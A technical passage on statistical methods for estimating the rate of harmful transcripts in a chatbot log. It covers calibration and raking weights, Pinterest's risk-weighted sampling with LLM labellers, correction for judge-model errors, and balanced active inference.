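Let d_k be the design weight of transcript k, **x**_k the list of facts known about it, and **t** the known totals of those facts over the whole log. The auditor looks for new weights w_k that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{k\in S}\frac{(w_k-d_k)^2}{2\,d_k}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{k\in S}w_k\,\mathbf x_k=\mathbf t$$

Dividing by d_k makes a change of 10 count for more in a weight of 20 than in a weight of 500. To solve the problem, one introduces a multiplier for each known total, collects the multipliers in a vector **λ**, and sets the derivative with respect to each w_k to zero. This gives (w_k − d_k)/d_k = **x**_k·**λ**, and therefore

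$$w_k=d_k\,(1+\mathbf x_k^{\top}\boldsymbol\lambda),\qquad \boldsymbol\lambda=\Bigl(\sum_{k\in S}d_k\,\mathbf x_k\mathbf x_k^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}(\mathbf t-\hat{\mathbf t})$$

where **t̂** contains the totals as the design weights estimate them. The second equation comes from putting the first into the constraint. In the example, **λ** has two entries, 0.111 for mental health and −0.005 for everything else, and 500 × 1.111 is the 555.6 found above.

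The labels do not appear in these equations, so an auditor measuring five harms in the same sample can calibrate once and use the same weights for all five. In *balance*, a paper on a weighting package from Meta, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) count this reuse as an advantage of weights in general.

Multiplying the new weights by the labels and adding up gives the estimated number of harmful transcripts in another form:

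$$\hat Y_{\text{cal}}=\hat Y+(\mathbf t-\hat{\mathbf t})^{\top}\hat{\mathbf B},\qquad \hat{\mathbf B}=\Bigl(\sum_{k\in S}d_k\,\mathbf x_k\mathbf x_k^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{k\in S}d_k\,\mathbf x_k\,y_k$$

Here Ŷ is the ordinary weighted estimate and **B̂** contains the coefficients from regressing the labels on the known facts. In the example, the coefficients are the two harm rates in the sample, 10% and 0.105%. The design weights undercounted mental-health transcripts by 5,000 and overcounted the others by 5,000, so the formula adds 500 harmful transcripts for the first group and subtracts 5 for the second, which again gives 5,995.

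Statisticians had known this formula since the 1970s as the generalised regression estimator. Särndal (2023), in *Comments on “Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics”*, recalls that he and others had derived it differently, by predicting the outcome for every unit in the population, adding up the predictions, and correcting the sum with the weighted prediction errors in the sample. Later he wrote the estimator as a weighted sum and was somewhat surprised to find that the weights reproduced the known totals. He and Deville, who first met in 1987, built a more general theory from this property.

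Särndal stresses that the regression model assists the estimate but does not have to be true. Even if the straight line fits badly, the calibrated estimate from a random sample still converges on the true harm rate as the sample grows. Unlike the plain weighted estimator, it has a small bias because its weights depend on the random sample, but in large samples this bias is negligible next to the standard error.

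### Raking and other ways to measure the change

In 1940 W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed a procedure, now called raking, that adjusts weights to match the totals for several sets of categories without matching every combination of them. It scales the weights to match one set of totals, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weights fit all the totals.

Suppose 600,000 of the million transcripts are in English, and the sample contains 1,220 English ones when the auditor expected 1,200. Scaling by topic multiplies the mental-health weights by 1.111 and the others by 0.995. Scaling by language then multiplies the English weights by 0.984 and the rest by 1.025, which moves the mental-health total from 50,000 to 50,111. Scaling by topic again corrects this and leaves the English total only 6 transcripts too high.

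| Transcripts | Number in sample | Design weight | Weight after raking | Weight from the linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, English | 50 | 500 | 545.5 | 546.5 |
| Mental health, other languages | 40 | 500 | 568.1 | 566.9 |
| Other topics, English | 1,170 | 500 | 489.5 | 489.5 |
| Other topics, other languages | 740 | 500 | 509.8 | 509.9 |

The last two columns are close but not the same. Deming and Stephan apparently thought that their procedure, raking, gave the least-squares solution, which is the linear one. Deville and Särndal showed that raking solves the same problem with a different measure of distance, Σ(w log(w/d) − w + d). Its weights have the form w_k = d_k exp(**x**_k·**λ**), so they are never negative. With a single set of non-overlapping categories, both distances give the same post-stratified weights.

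Other distances keep each weight within limits. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, mention common limits, such as half and twice the design weight, or a quarter and four times. Tight limits may leave no set of weights that reproduces the totals, or may push many weights against a limit. Haziza and Beaumont suggest starting with the linear formula, switching to a method such as raking if any weights are negative, and imposing limits if some of the new weights are extreme.

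### Only the unpredictable part of the labels matters

The choice of distance makes little difference to the precision of the estimate. As with balancing, the weights reproduce exactly the part of the labels that a regression on the known facts would predict, so only the residuals E_k = y_k − **x**_k·**B** contribute to the error:

$$\hat Y_{\text{cal}}-Y=\sum_{k\in S}w_kE_k-\sum_{k=1}^{N}E_k\ \approx\ \sum_{k\in S}d_kE_k-\sum_{k=1}^{N}E_k$$

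Replacing w_k with d_k in the last step changes the estimated rate by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, while the estimate's error shrinks like 1/√n. In a large sample, the calibrated estimate therefore behaves like an ordinary weighted estimate of the residuals. Deville and Särndal proved this for every distance in their family, and they found little difference in variance between the distances in simulations with moderate and fairly large samples.

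For a simple random sample, calibration therefore multiplies the variance of the estimated harm rate by about (1 − R²), the same factor as balancing. In the mental-health example, R² is about 0.08, and the standard error falls from 0.173 to 0.166 percentage points. For rarer harms the gain would be very small, as it was for balancing.

A better predictor would help more, because a straight line describes a rare yes-or-no outcome poorly. Changbao Wu and Randy Sitter proposed a remedy in 2001, cited in *Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics* (Ardilly, Haziza and colleagues, 2023). The statistician fits a non-linear model, computes its prediction for every unit in the population, and calibrates on the number of units and the total of the predictions. Household surveys can seldom do this because they lack individual data on people outside the sample. A chatbot's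 operator has the whole log, so an auditor with access to it could calibrate on the sum of the risk scores.

### How calibration goes wrong

The linear formula can produce negative weights. For example, suppose ten transcripts are sampled from a log of 1,000, each with a design weight of 100. Five are 1,000 words long, four are 3,000 and one is 10,000, so the sample averages 2,700 words, while the log averages 1,700. Calibrating on the number of transcripts and the total number of words changes the weights to 125 for the 1,000-word transcripts, 96 for the 3,000-word ones and −7 for the 10,000-word one. If only the longest transcript is harmful, the estimated number of harmful transcripts in the log is −7.

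Haziza and Beaumont explain that negative weights tend to appear when there are many constraints or when the sample's estimate of a known total is far from the true value. Negative weights may do little damage to the overall estimate, but readers of an audit would not accept them. Raking avoids them, though it can produce very large weights instead.

Small categories cause problems whichever distance function is used. If a category holds 0.25% of the traffic, a simple random sample of 2,000 contains five of its transcripts on average. With twenty such categories, there is about a one-in-eight chance that at least one has no transcripts in the sample, in which case no weights can reproduce its total. If a category has only one transcript in the sample, calibration raises its weight from 500 to 2,500. If that transcript is harmful, it alone adds 0.25 percentage points to the estimated harm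 rate. Haziza and Beaumont recommend merging small categories before calibrating.

Another way to handle cells with few sampled outputs is to match only the separate totals for topic and language. Like balancing on those totals, this does little to improve estimates of a harm concentrated in one combination, such as French health questions, although Deville and Särndal say that the loss from ignoring combinations is often small in practice.

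Each constraint also costs a little precision because the auditor is estimating one more coefficient from the same labels. For post-stratification on prompt categories, in a simple random sample that is a small part of the log, the standard approximation is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac1n\sum_h W_hS_h^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_h(1-W_h)\,S_h^2$$

The first term is the variance of a stratified sample with proportional allocation. The second is the variance added because the category sizes were not fixed in advance. If the labels vary equally in all categories, 20 categories and 2,000 labels add about 1% to the variance, and 200 categories add about 10%, which is more than calibration is likely to remove for a rare harm. The second term is larger when the harm is concentrated in a small category. In the earlier example with 3,000 labels, stratifying in proportion to traffic cuts the variance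 by 1.2%, but post-stratifying cuts it by only about 0.7%. Tillé warns that the usual variance estimate for the regression estimator leaves out the second term, which makes the result look slightly too precise.

Survey statisticians have two main ways to deal with too many constraints. One is to start with no calibration, repeatedly add the variable that most reduces the estimated mean squared error, and stop when adding another would increase that error. The other, ridge calibration, sets a penalty for missing each total and allows the less important totals to be slightly wrong.

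A short list of variables doesn't help if they have little to do with the outcome. *Criteria for choosing between calibration weighting and survey weighting* proposes a measure, calculated separately for each outcome, that combines the bias from calibration with the quality of the regression, and uses it to decide whether calibrated or plain weights suit that outcome better. In an audit, calibration could well improve the estimate for a common harm but not for a rare one.

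The most damaging mistake is to measure a variable one way in the sample and another way in the known total. Skinner's *Calibration Weighting And Non-Sampling Errors* gives an example from Britain's Labour Force Survey. The government knows how many people claim unemployment benefit, and adjusting the survey to match that number may reduce the variance of the unemployment estimate by 35%. But people under-report their claims to interviewers, so the adjustment gives too much weight to those who do report them and may make estimated unemployment 12% too high.

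The same thing would happen if a classifier counted the mental-health transcripts in the log but human labellers identified them in the sample. Suppose the classifier counts 50,000 in the log and 100 in the sample, and the labellers accept only 80 of those 100. Calibrating the 80 to a total of 50,000 gives each a weight of 625, which is a quarter too high. The auditor should use the classifier's categories for both the log and the sample, even where the labellers are more accurate. As with balancing, classification errors that appear in both only reduce precision somewhat.

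Skinner recommends testing, before calibrating, whether the sample differs from the known totals by more than chance would explain. If 100 mental-health transcripts are expected, finding 90 is ordinary, because the standard deviation is about 10. Finding 50 would suggest that the extraction had lost some transcripts or that the classifier had changed. Reweighting would then hide the fault, and it would correct the harm rate only if the missing transcripts were like the ones that remained.

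### Balancing, calibration or both

An auditor can use the same known variables to balance the sample when choosing which transcripts to label, and to calibrate it when setting how much each labelled transcript counts. To first order, both methods remove the same variance, because both leave only the residuals from a regression on those variables. Using both therefore does not give the reduction twice. If the sample is perfectly balanced, **t̂** equals **t**, **λ** is zero, and every calibrated weight equals its design weight.

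The landing phase leaves real balanced samples slightly unbalanced, so calibration still makes a small correction. If a balanced sample contained 99 mental-health transcripts instead of 100, their weights would rise from 500 to 505, not to 556.

Deville and Tillé also tested balancing and calibration together in their simulation with 20 clusters of Swedish municipalities and four balancing variables. Calibration produced at least one negative weight in 32% of the samples that were not balanced on all four variables, but a negative weight appeared only once in the balanced samples. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the eight variables not used for balancing, relative to samples with neither adjustment.

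| Variable | Balancing only | Calibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 1985 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Conservative council seats | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Property values | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| All council seats | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Calibration alone did better than balancing alone on five of the eight variables and worse on three. For the 1985 population, it did slightly worse than using neither method. Clusters were already chosen in proportion to their 1975 population, so the other variables probably explained little of the remaining variation. Using both methods was best, or tied for best, on seven of the eight variables.

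These differences would be much smaller in an audit with thousands of labels. Four constraints are a lot for a sample of 20, but with a sample of 2,000, calibration alone would already give stable weights. Balancing is more useful when the auditor also wants separate estimates for small groups, such as a language with 40 labels. It can guarantee that the sample includes roughly the planned number of transcripts from the group, whereas calibration can only reweight the transcripts already drawn.

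Calibration cannot replace a good choice of inclusion probabilities. Weighting up 90 mental-health transcripts makes them represent the right number of transcripts, but the auditor still has only 90 labels from the category with most of the harm. Neyman allocation would have sampled several hundred from that category.

Calibration is flexible because the auditor can use totals that were not available when the sample was drawn, or totals for which the operator will not release individual records. It can also compensate for transcripts that labellers could not judge, if these resemble the judged transcripts with the same known characteristics. But choosing variables late is a risk in an audit, since someone could try several sets of weights and report the lowest harm rate. Fixing the variables before anyone sees the labels prevents this.

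Tillé advises using both methods whenever the data allow. He also recommends keeping the balancing variables among the calibration variables, even if better ones have since become available. If an auditor balances on language and later calibrates only on topic, the new weights will disturb the language totals, and the auditor will lose some of the benefit of balancing. Tillé allows one exception, for balancing variables that add no information about the outcome once the calibration variables are known. This can happen when the two are the same quantities measured at different times and the calibration totals are more recent.

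## Pinterest's daily measurement of rare violations

For a rare harm, labelling more of the transcripts likely to contain it helps much more than balancing or calibration. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses this kind of unequal sampling to measure policy violations. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the system has run every day for over a year, across several policies. It uses neither balancing nor calibration to category totals, so it is a good test of how much well-chosen inclusion probabilities can achieve alone.

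The system measures prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content. If item j had C_j views in a day, and Y_j is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if not, the prevalence is

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_jY_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Other platforms count in the same way. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample than a post seen once. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) adds that the company samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and that for the rarest violations it can publish only an upper limit on prevalence.

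A transcript usually has one reader, so C_j is 1 and θ becomes the harm rate. An auditor could also set C_j to the number of messages, to estimate the share of messages that belong to harmful conversations. The risk scores, the weighting and the treatment of label errors also apply to transcripts. A single label on a popular image covers thousands of views, an advantage lost with transcripts because each label covers only one transcript. Meta's figures leave out private conversations, the part of its service most like a chat log.

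### Drawing by views and risk

Each item receives a sampling weight, and its chance of selection in any one draw is its share of the total weight:

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),\qquad p_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The risk score s_j comes from models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the draw. If both are zero, every item has the same chance of being drawn. Pinterest sets both to 1, so an item with twice the views or about twice the score is twice as likely to be drawn. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report the effect on the sample in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, a paper on a related Pinterest system. When the draw used views alone, about 80% of the sample had risk scores below 0.1, and each 0.1-wide range of scores above 0.3 held about 2%. When the draw also used the risk score, every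 range held at least 7%.

The floor ε, a small positive number, keeps every item eligible, even one with a score of zero, much as a minimum number of labels per category does in a stratified sample. New items often have no score yet, so Pinterest gives them a substitute score, such as the day's median. But a very small floor protects the estimate only in theory. With the value in the paper's simulations, one in a million, an item scored zero is 500,000 times less likely to be drawn than an equally viewed item scored 0.5. An auditor whose risk model gives many scores near zero should set the floor much higher.

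Tens of millions of items may receive views in a day, and Pinterest draws its sample in one pass without holding them all in memory. For each item, the program picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes a key, −log(U)/w_j. It keeps a reservoir of the m items with the smallest keys. Once the reservoir is full, a new item replaces the item with the largest key if the new item's key is smaller. Items with larger weights w_j tend to have smaller keys, so they are more likely to stay.

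The inclusion probabilities are only roughly proportional to the weights. Efraimidis (2010), in *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams*, gives the example of drawing two items from four with weights 1, 1, 1 and 2. Exact proportionality would give the heaviest item a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.4, but this method gives 0.7 and 0.433. The distortion is negligible when each item's chance of selection is small. An auditor with a stored log can list its entries and doesn't need a reservoir, but an operator that samples traffic as it arrives might need one.

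### The cost of a poor risk score

To estimate the prevalence, Pinterest divides each sampled item's views by its draw probability. With draws J₁ to J_m, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m C_{J_i}Y_{J_i}/p_{J_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^m C_{J_i}/p_{J_i}}$$

Dividing by the draw probability cancels its effect on average, as with the design weights described earlier, so an inaccurate score biases neither total. Taking the ratio of the two totals adds a small bias that vanishes in large samples. An auditor who knows the number of transcripts can avoid this bias by dividing by that number instead of an estimate of it.

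A bad score makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a log has 5 million transcripts, of which 5,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A risk model scores 100,000 of them at 0.5 and the rest at 0.01, and the auditor draws 3,000 to label, with probability proportional to the score. About half the sample comes from each group. Each sampled transcript represents 66 transcripts if it has the high score and 3,300 if it has the low score.

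| Risk score | Harmful transcripts with a high score | Harmful transcripts expected in the sample | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4,750 of 5,000 | 72 | ±0.042 |
| Mediocre | 3,000 of 5,000 | 46 | ±0.102 |
| Useless | 100 of 5,000 | 3 | ±0.158 |
| None (simple random sample) | | 3 | ±0.113 |

The estimate averages 0.1% in every row. Sampling with the mediocre score finds 15 times as many harmful transcripts as simple random sampling, but its margin of error is only 10% smaller, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 2,000 harmful transcripts the score missed. Each one drawn adds 0.066 percentage points to the estimate, but more than half of all samples would contain none of them. In those cases, the auditor would typically report about 0.06%, with a calculated margin of about ±0.02 percentage points, and the true rate would lie well outside that margin.

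Pinterest's dashboards track the unevenness of the weights with a measure from the statistician Leslie Kish, the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},\qquad a_i=\frac{C_{J_i}}{p_{J_i}}$$

The effective size is m when the values of a_i are equal and smaller when they are uneven. Dobi and colleagues offer 1.96√(θ/ESS) as a rough margin of error for planning. In the example, the effective size is about 1,545 for all three scores, which gives a margin of ±0.158. This margin is correct for the useless score but almost four times too wide for the good one, because Kish's measure assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, whereas a good risk score gives harmful transcripts small weights.

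The paper's simulations show the same effect, up to a point. Each of 500 runs draws 10,000 items from an artificial population of 300,000, which has a few very popular items, a violation rate of about 0.5% and an imperfect risk score. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, as much as 3.4 times as many labels would have, even though the effective sample size fell to 43% of the actual size. At γ = 2, the interval narrowed by roughly another 15%, but the effective size fell to 8%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few very large weights dominated each estimate.

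Pinterest therefore recommends the smallest exponent that finds enough violations. If an auditor's score is an accurate probability of harm, sampling each transcript in proportion to the square root of its score (γ = ½) gives the smallest variance in theory. This is Neyman allocation applied to single transcripts. The simulated scores were not probabilities, which may be why steeper exponents worked well there.

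Another simulation made the risk score worse at separating violations from other items, as might happen when a model becomes outdated. The average estimate stayed within a relative error of 0.3% of the true rate. The interval widened by 27% when the score was moderately worse and by 63% when it was much worse. The effective size barely changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found.

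In production, including the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with drawing by views alone. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much narrower the intervals became. Detecting a change of 5.0% to 6.5% in a weekly average took between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, which is far more than most auditors could afford to pay people to produce.

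*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reweighting to model outputs. The method samples responses from versions of a model steered towards harmful behaviour, then weights each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the steered one. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals and estimates the chance of a harmful response to a given prompt, whereas an audit of the log examines the prompts that users actually sent and the responses they received.

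### One sample, many breakdowns

Pinterest stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each country, part of the app and so on. To estimate the prevalence in segment g, it counts only the views C_{jg} from that segment and divides by the segment's total views D_g, which it knows exactly from its logs:

$$\hat\theta_g=\frac{1}{D_g}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{C_{J_i g}\,Y_{J_i}}{p_{J_i}}$$

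A single daily sample can therefore provide any number of breakdowns without new labels. An auditor could break down results by prompt category, language or user group in the same way. But the estimate for a group is less precise when fewer labels fall within it. In the example with 3,000 labels, a category with 2% of the traffic and only low scores would receive about 30 labels.

Pinterest uses these known totals only as denominators, so each segment's weighted share of the sample varies by chance. An auditor with the same records could calibrate the weights afterwards without labelling any more outputs.

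Dobi and colleagues find that labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics often affect the daily figure more than sampling error does. The system draws a new sample every day, so it does not have to assume anything about the mix, and its breakdowns can help distinguish a change in the mix from a change within topics.

Pinterest does reuse labels across different mixes of content in its A/B tests, which compare versions of the service on different groups of users. Xu and colleagues divide the risk scores into buckets and estimate the violation rate in each from the daily sample. They then weight each bucket's rate by its share of a test group's views, which is a form of post-stratification. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. In one test that filtered out high-scoring items, however, the method estimated a fall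 of 1.03 points in prevalence, while direct labelling gave 0.70. The method assumes that items with the same score have the same violation rate in every group. Xu and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail across subjects, for example when estimating how many images are AI-generated in art and in home decor.

### Label errors when violations are rare

Pinterest can afford so many labels because a language model assigns them, at about 95% less than the cost of human review. The margins of error so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose the judge model catches a share r of the real violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share f of everything else (its false-positive rate). The measured rate is then

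$$\theta_{\text{measured}}=r\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)$$

With a true rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Reducing the sensitivity to 50% would lower the measured rate only to 0.15%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives. False positives also make improvements look smaller. If the true rate halved, the measured rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.145%.

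Uneven weights concentrate this error in very few transcripts. In the example with the good risk score, this judge would correctly flag about 65 sampled transcripts and wrongly flag about three. Half of the mistakes would be in the low-scoring group, where each sampled transcript counts as 3,300. Those one or two wrong labels would add about as much to the estimate as all 65 correct ones. People could easily check all 68. When its figure jumps, Pinterest similarly sends the flagged items that affect the figure most to policy specialists.

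The standard statistical remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat\theta_{\text{measured}}-\hat f}{\hat r-\hat f}$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{RG}})\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{measured}})+\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)+(1-\hat\theta_{\text{RG}})^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat r-\hat f)^2}$$

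For a rare harm, the uncertainty about f, the judge's false-positive rate, matters most. If people check the judge on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless transcripts and f is 0.1%, its standard error is 0.058 points. That is as large as the standard error from having people label 3,000 random transcripts without using the judge. Reducing the standard error of f to 0.01 points would take about 100,000 checks. The correction therefore saves human labels only if f is well below the harm rate, or if the auditor finds a way to measure f with fewer checks.

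In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to judge models and divide the human checks between harmful and harmless transcripts to narrow the confidence interval. For rare harms, nearly all the checks would go to harmless transcripts.

Medical surveys show how wide the intervals can become. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrected an HIV rate among pregnant women from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 points, largely because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. In a 2020 survey of Covid antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people tested positive, and the test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*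 (2020) put the 95% interval for the true rate at 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that even 0% was consistent with the test results.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. The rule is sensible for Pinterest, but an auditor of rare harms would struggle to show that the correction was unnecessary. If the measured rate is 0.1%, the threshold for the false-positive rate is 0.01%, and the auditor would need about 30,000 harmless transcripts with no false positives to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

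Selected test examples cannot give the right value of f. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on expert-labelled examples of adult content, about half of them violating. The judges' false-positive rates ranged from 0.5 percentage points below one non-expert reviewer's, for GPT-5 with a prompt designed to minimise false positives, to 57 points above it, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For newer models, Dobi and colleagues report differences between 2.7 points lower and 3.7 points higher. Test sets like these deliberately include difficult cases, so judges probably have far higher error rates on them than on ordinary content. Pinterest uses them to compare judges and detect deterioration. It estimates r and f from a random part of its daily sample, which people label and the company weights in the same way as the rest. The weighting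 matters because a judge may make more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others.

Sensitivity is a minor concern only while it is reasonably high. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent whose automated pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number for any judge that is better than chance, so it cannot correct for the missed defects. Much of the failure came from the system's design, because the check ignored the judge model's quality scores. In another set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a possible bug in 125, but the check passed all 125. Zhang and colleagues also found that the system was worst at catching defects that appear only across several turns, such as an order that no longer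 matches what the customer asked for. In an audit, people therefore need to read some of the transcripts that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged.

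## Balanced Active Inference: the cube method with a predictive model

Pinterest uses its risk score only to choose which items to label, but a model's predictions can also go into the estimate itself. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model predicts the label of every transcript, and a labelled random sample then corrects its average error:

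$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\hat f_k+\frac1N\sum_{k\in S}\frac{y_k-\hat f_k}{\pi_k}$$

Here f̂_k is the prediction for transcript k, which can be a verdict of 0 or 1 or a probability. Suppose the predictions for a log of 1,000,000 transcripts add up to 8,000 harmful ones. In a random sample of 2,000 transcripts, the predictions add up to 15, but people find 11 harmful transcripts. Each sampled transcript represents 500 in the log, so the predicted total is too high by an estimated (15 − 11) × 500 = 2,000. The corrected estimate is 6,000 harmful transcripts, or 0.6%.

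The estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor, because the weighted errors in the sample add up, on average, to the model's total error. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) points out that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976 as the generalised difference estimator. The regression estimator behind calibration fits its predictions to the sampled labels, whereas here the auditor fixes the model before drawing the sample.

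A poor model can still make the estimate much less precise, because the variance now depends on the errors y_k − f̂_k instead of the labels. For example, if the true harm rate is 0.1%, a judge model that flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 0.5% of harmless ones is wrong about 0.51% of transcripts. With an equal-probability sample, using its verdicts as predictions would multiply the variance by five and more than double the margin of error. Replacing each flag with the probability that a flagged transcript is harmful, about 15% here, would instead make the variance 14% lower than with no predictions. PPI++, a refinement by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, makes a similar adjustment by scaling the predictions according to their quality.

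### Labelling uncertain items more often

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, keep this estimator but label more of the items about which the model is uncertain. They decide on each item separately, as if by tossing a weighted coin. For the harm rate in a fixed log, the variance is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Bigl(\frac1{\pi_k}-1\Bigr)(y_k-\hat f_k)^2$$

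For a given expected number of labels, this is smallest on average when π_k is proportional to the root mean square prediction error for transcripts with the same features. This is Neyman's rule again, applied to prediction errors instead of labels. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past labelled data to predict |y_k − f̂_k|. Its output, û_k, estimates the size of the error but not its sign.

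For yes-or-no labels, Balanced Active Inference uses the more likely answer as the prediction and 2·min(p, 1 − p) as the uncertainty, where p is the model's probability of a "yes". If a harm is rare, p is below one half for almost every transcript, so the prediction is almost always "harmless". That prediction adds nothing to the ordinary weighted estimate, and the uncertainty is 2p, twice the risk score. For rare harms, this form of active inference is therefore nearly the same as Pinterest's method.

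The outcomes in their own experiments were more common. One experiment used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election and a model that used people's backgrounds to predict whether they approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. Active inference needed over 85% fewer labels than simple random sampling to get an equally narrow interval. It needed only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with equal inclusion probabilities, so most of the saving came from the predictions.

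### Replacing the coin tosses with a balanced draw

Independent coin tosses leave the number of labels to chance. If an auditor plans for 3,000, the actual number has a standard deviation of about 55. The sample may also happen to contain too many or too few of the uncertain transcripts. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Active Inference*, use the cube method to control this. Their paper is the closest published use of balanced sampling to the auditor's problem of spending a limited label budget. The algorithm has four steps:

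1. Split the data and train two models on the labelled part. One predicts the label, and the other predicts the absolute error û of the first. Both are XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees.
2. Give every item in the rest of the data an inclusion probability that mixes its uncertainty with a uniform rate:

$$\pi_k=\tau\,\frac{n\,\hat u_k}{\sum_{j}\hat u_j}+(1-\tau)\,\frac nN,\qquad \tau=0.5$$

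3. Draw the sample with the cube method, so that it reproduces the known total of the uncertainties:

$$\sum_{k\in S}\frac{\hat u_k}{\pi_k}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\hat u_k$$

4. Label the sample and apply the difference estimator.

Like Pinterest's floor, the uniform half prevents enormous weights. With τ = 0.5, it also makes û_k/π_k larger for uncertain items, so the balancing condition limits how many of them the sample can contain. If τ were 1, this ratio would be the same for every item, and the condition would only fix the sample size. The cube method with that single condition is known as pivotal sampling, the subject of *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling* (2012).

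### The variance theorem and its conditions

Let f_k be the true probability of harm for transcripts with the same features as transcript k, and let ε_k = y_k − f_k be the part of the label that no model could predict from those features. Chen and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, the error of the estimate is approximately normal in large datasets, with variance V/N, where

$$V_{\text{balanced}}=E\!\left[\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\right]+\operatorname{Var}(f)$$

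$$V_{\text{independent}}=V_{\text{balanced}}+E\!\left[(f-\hat f)^2\Bigl(\frac1\pi-1\Bigr)\right]$$

The formulas include Var(f) because they treat the log as a sample from a larger process. This term is the same for both designs and drops out if the auditor wants only the rate in this log. The extra term for independent draws comes from the model's systematic error, f − f̂. According to the theorem, balancing removes this extra term completely, so a biased predictor would do as well as one that gave the true probability for every transcript.

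A balanced draw removes only the part of the error that is linear in the balancing variable. Here that variable is û, which estimates the size of the error f − f̂ but not its sign. Suppose the predictor is off by 0.1 on half of the log and by 0.3 on the other half, and û gets both sizes exactly right. If the predictions are always too low, f − f̂ equals û and balancing on û cancels the error. If half of the predictions in each group are too low and half are too high, û carries no information about the sign, and balancing on it cancels nothing.

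The regularity conditions must therefore rule out the second case. They could require f − f̂ to be proportional to û, which is a strong assumption about a model's errors. Or they could require the predictor to approach the truth as the data grow, but then the extra term also disappears for independent draws, so balancing has no advantage over them. In practice, an auditor can expect balancing on û to help if the model's larger errors are mostly in one direction.

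Skalnes and Oberst reach a compatible result for a simpler design, which in effect repeats the coin tosses until the sample has exactly the planned size. In large samples its variance is never higher than that of independent draws with the same inclusion probabilities. The gain depends on the covariance between the estimate and the sample size, which is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat p,\,|S|)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-\pi_k)(y_k-\hat f_k)$$

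When the sample is a tiny part of the log, this is almost exactly the model's average error. If the predictions add up to the right total, fixing the sample size has no benefit. In the paper's experiments, the clear improvements tended to occur when the predictor was poorly calibrated.

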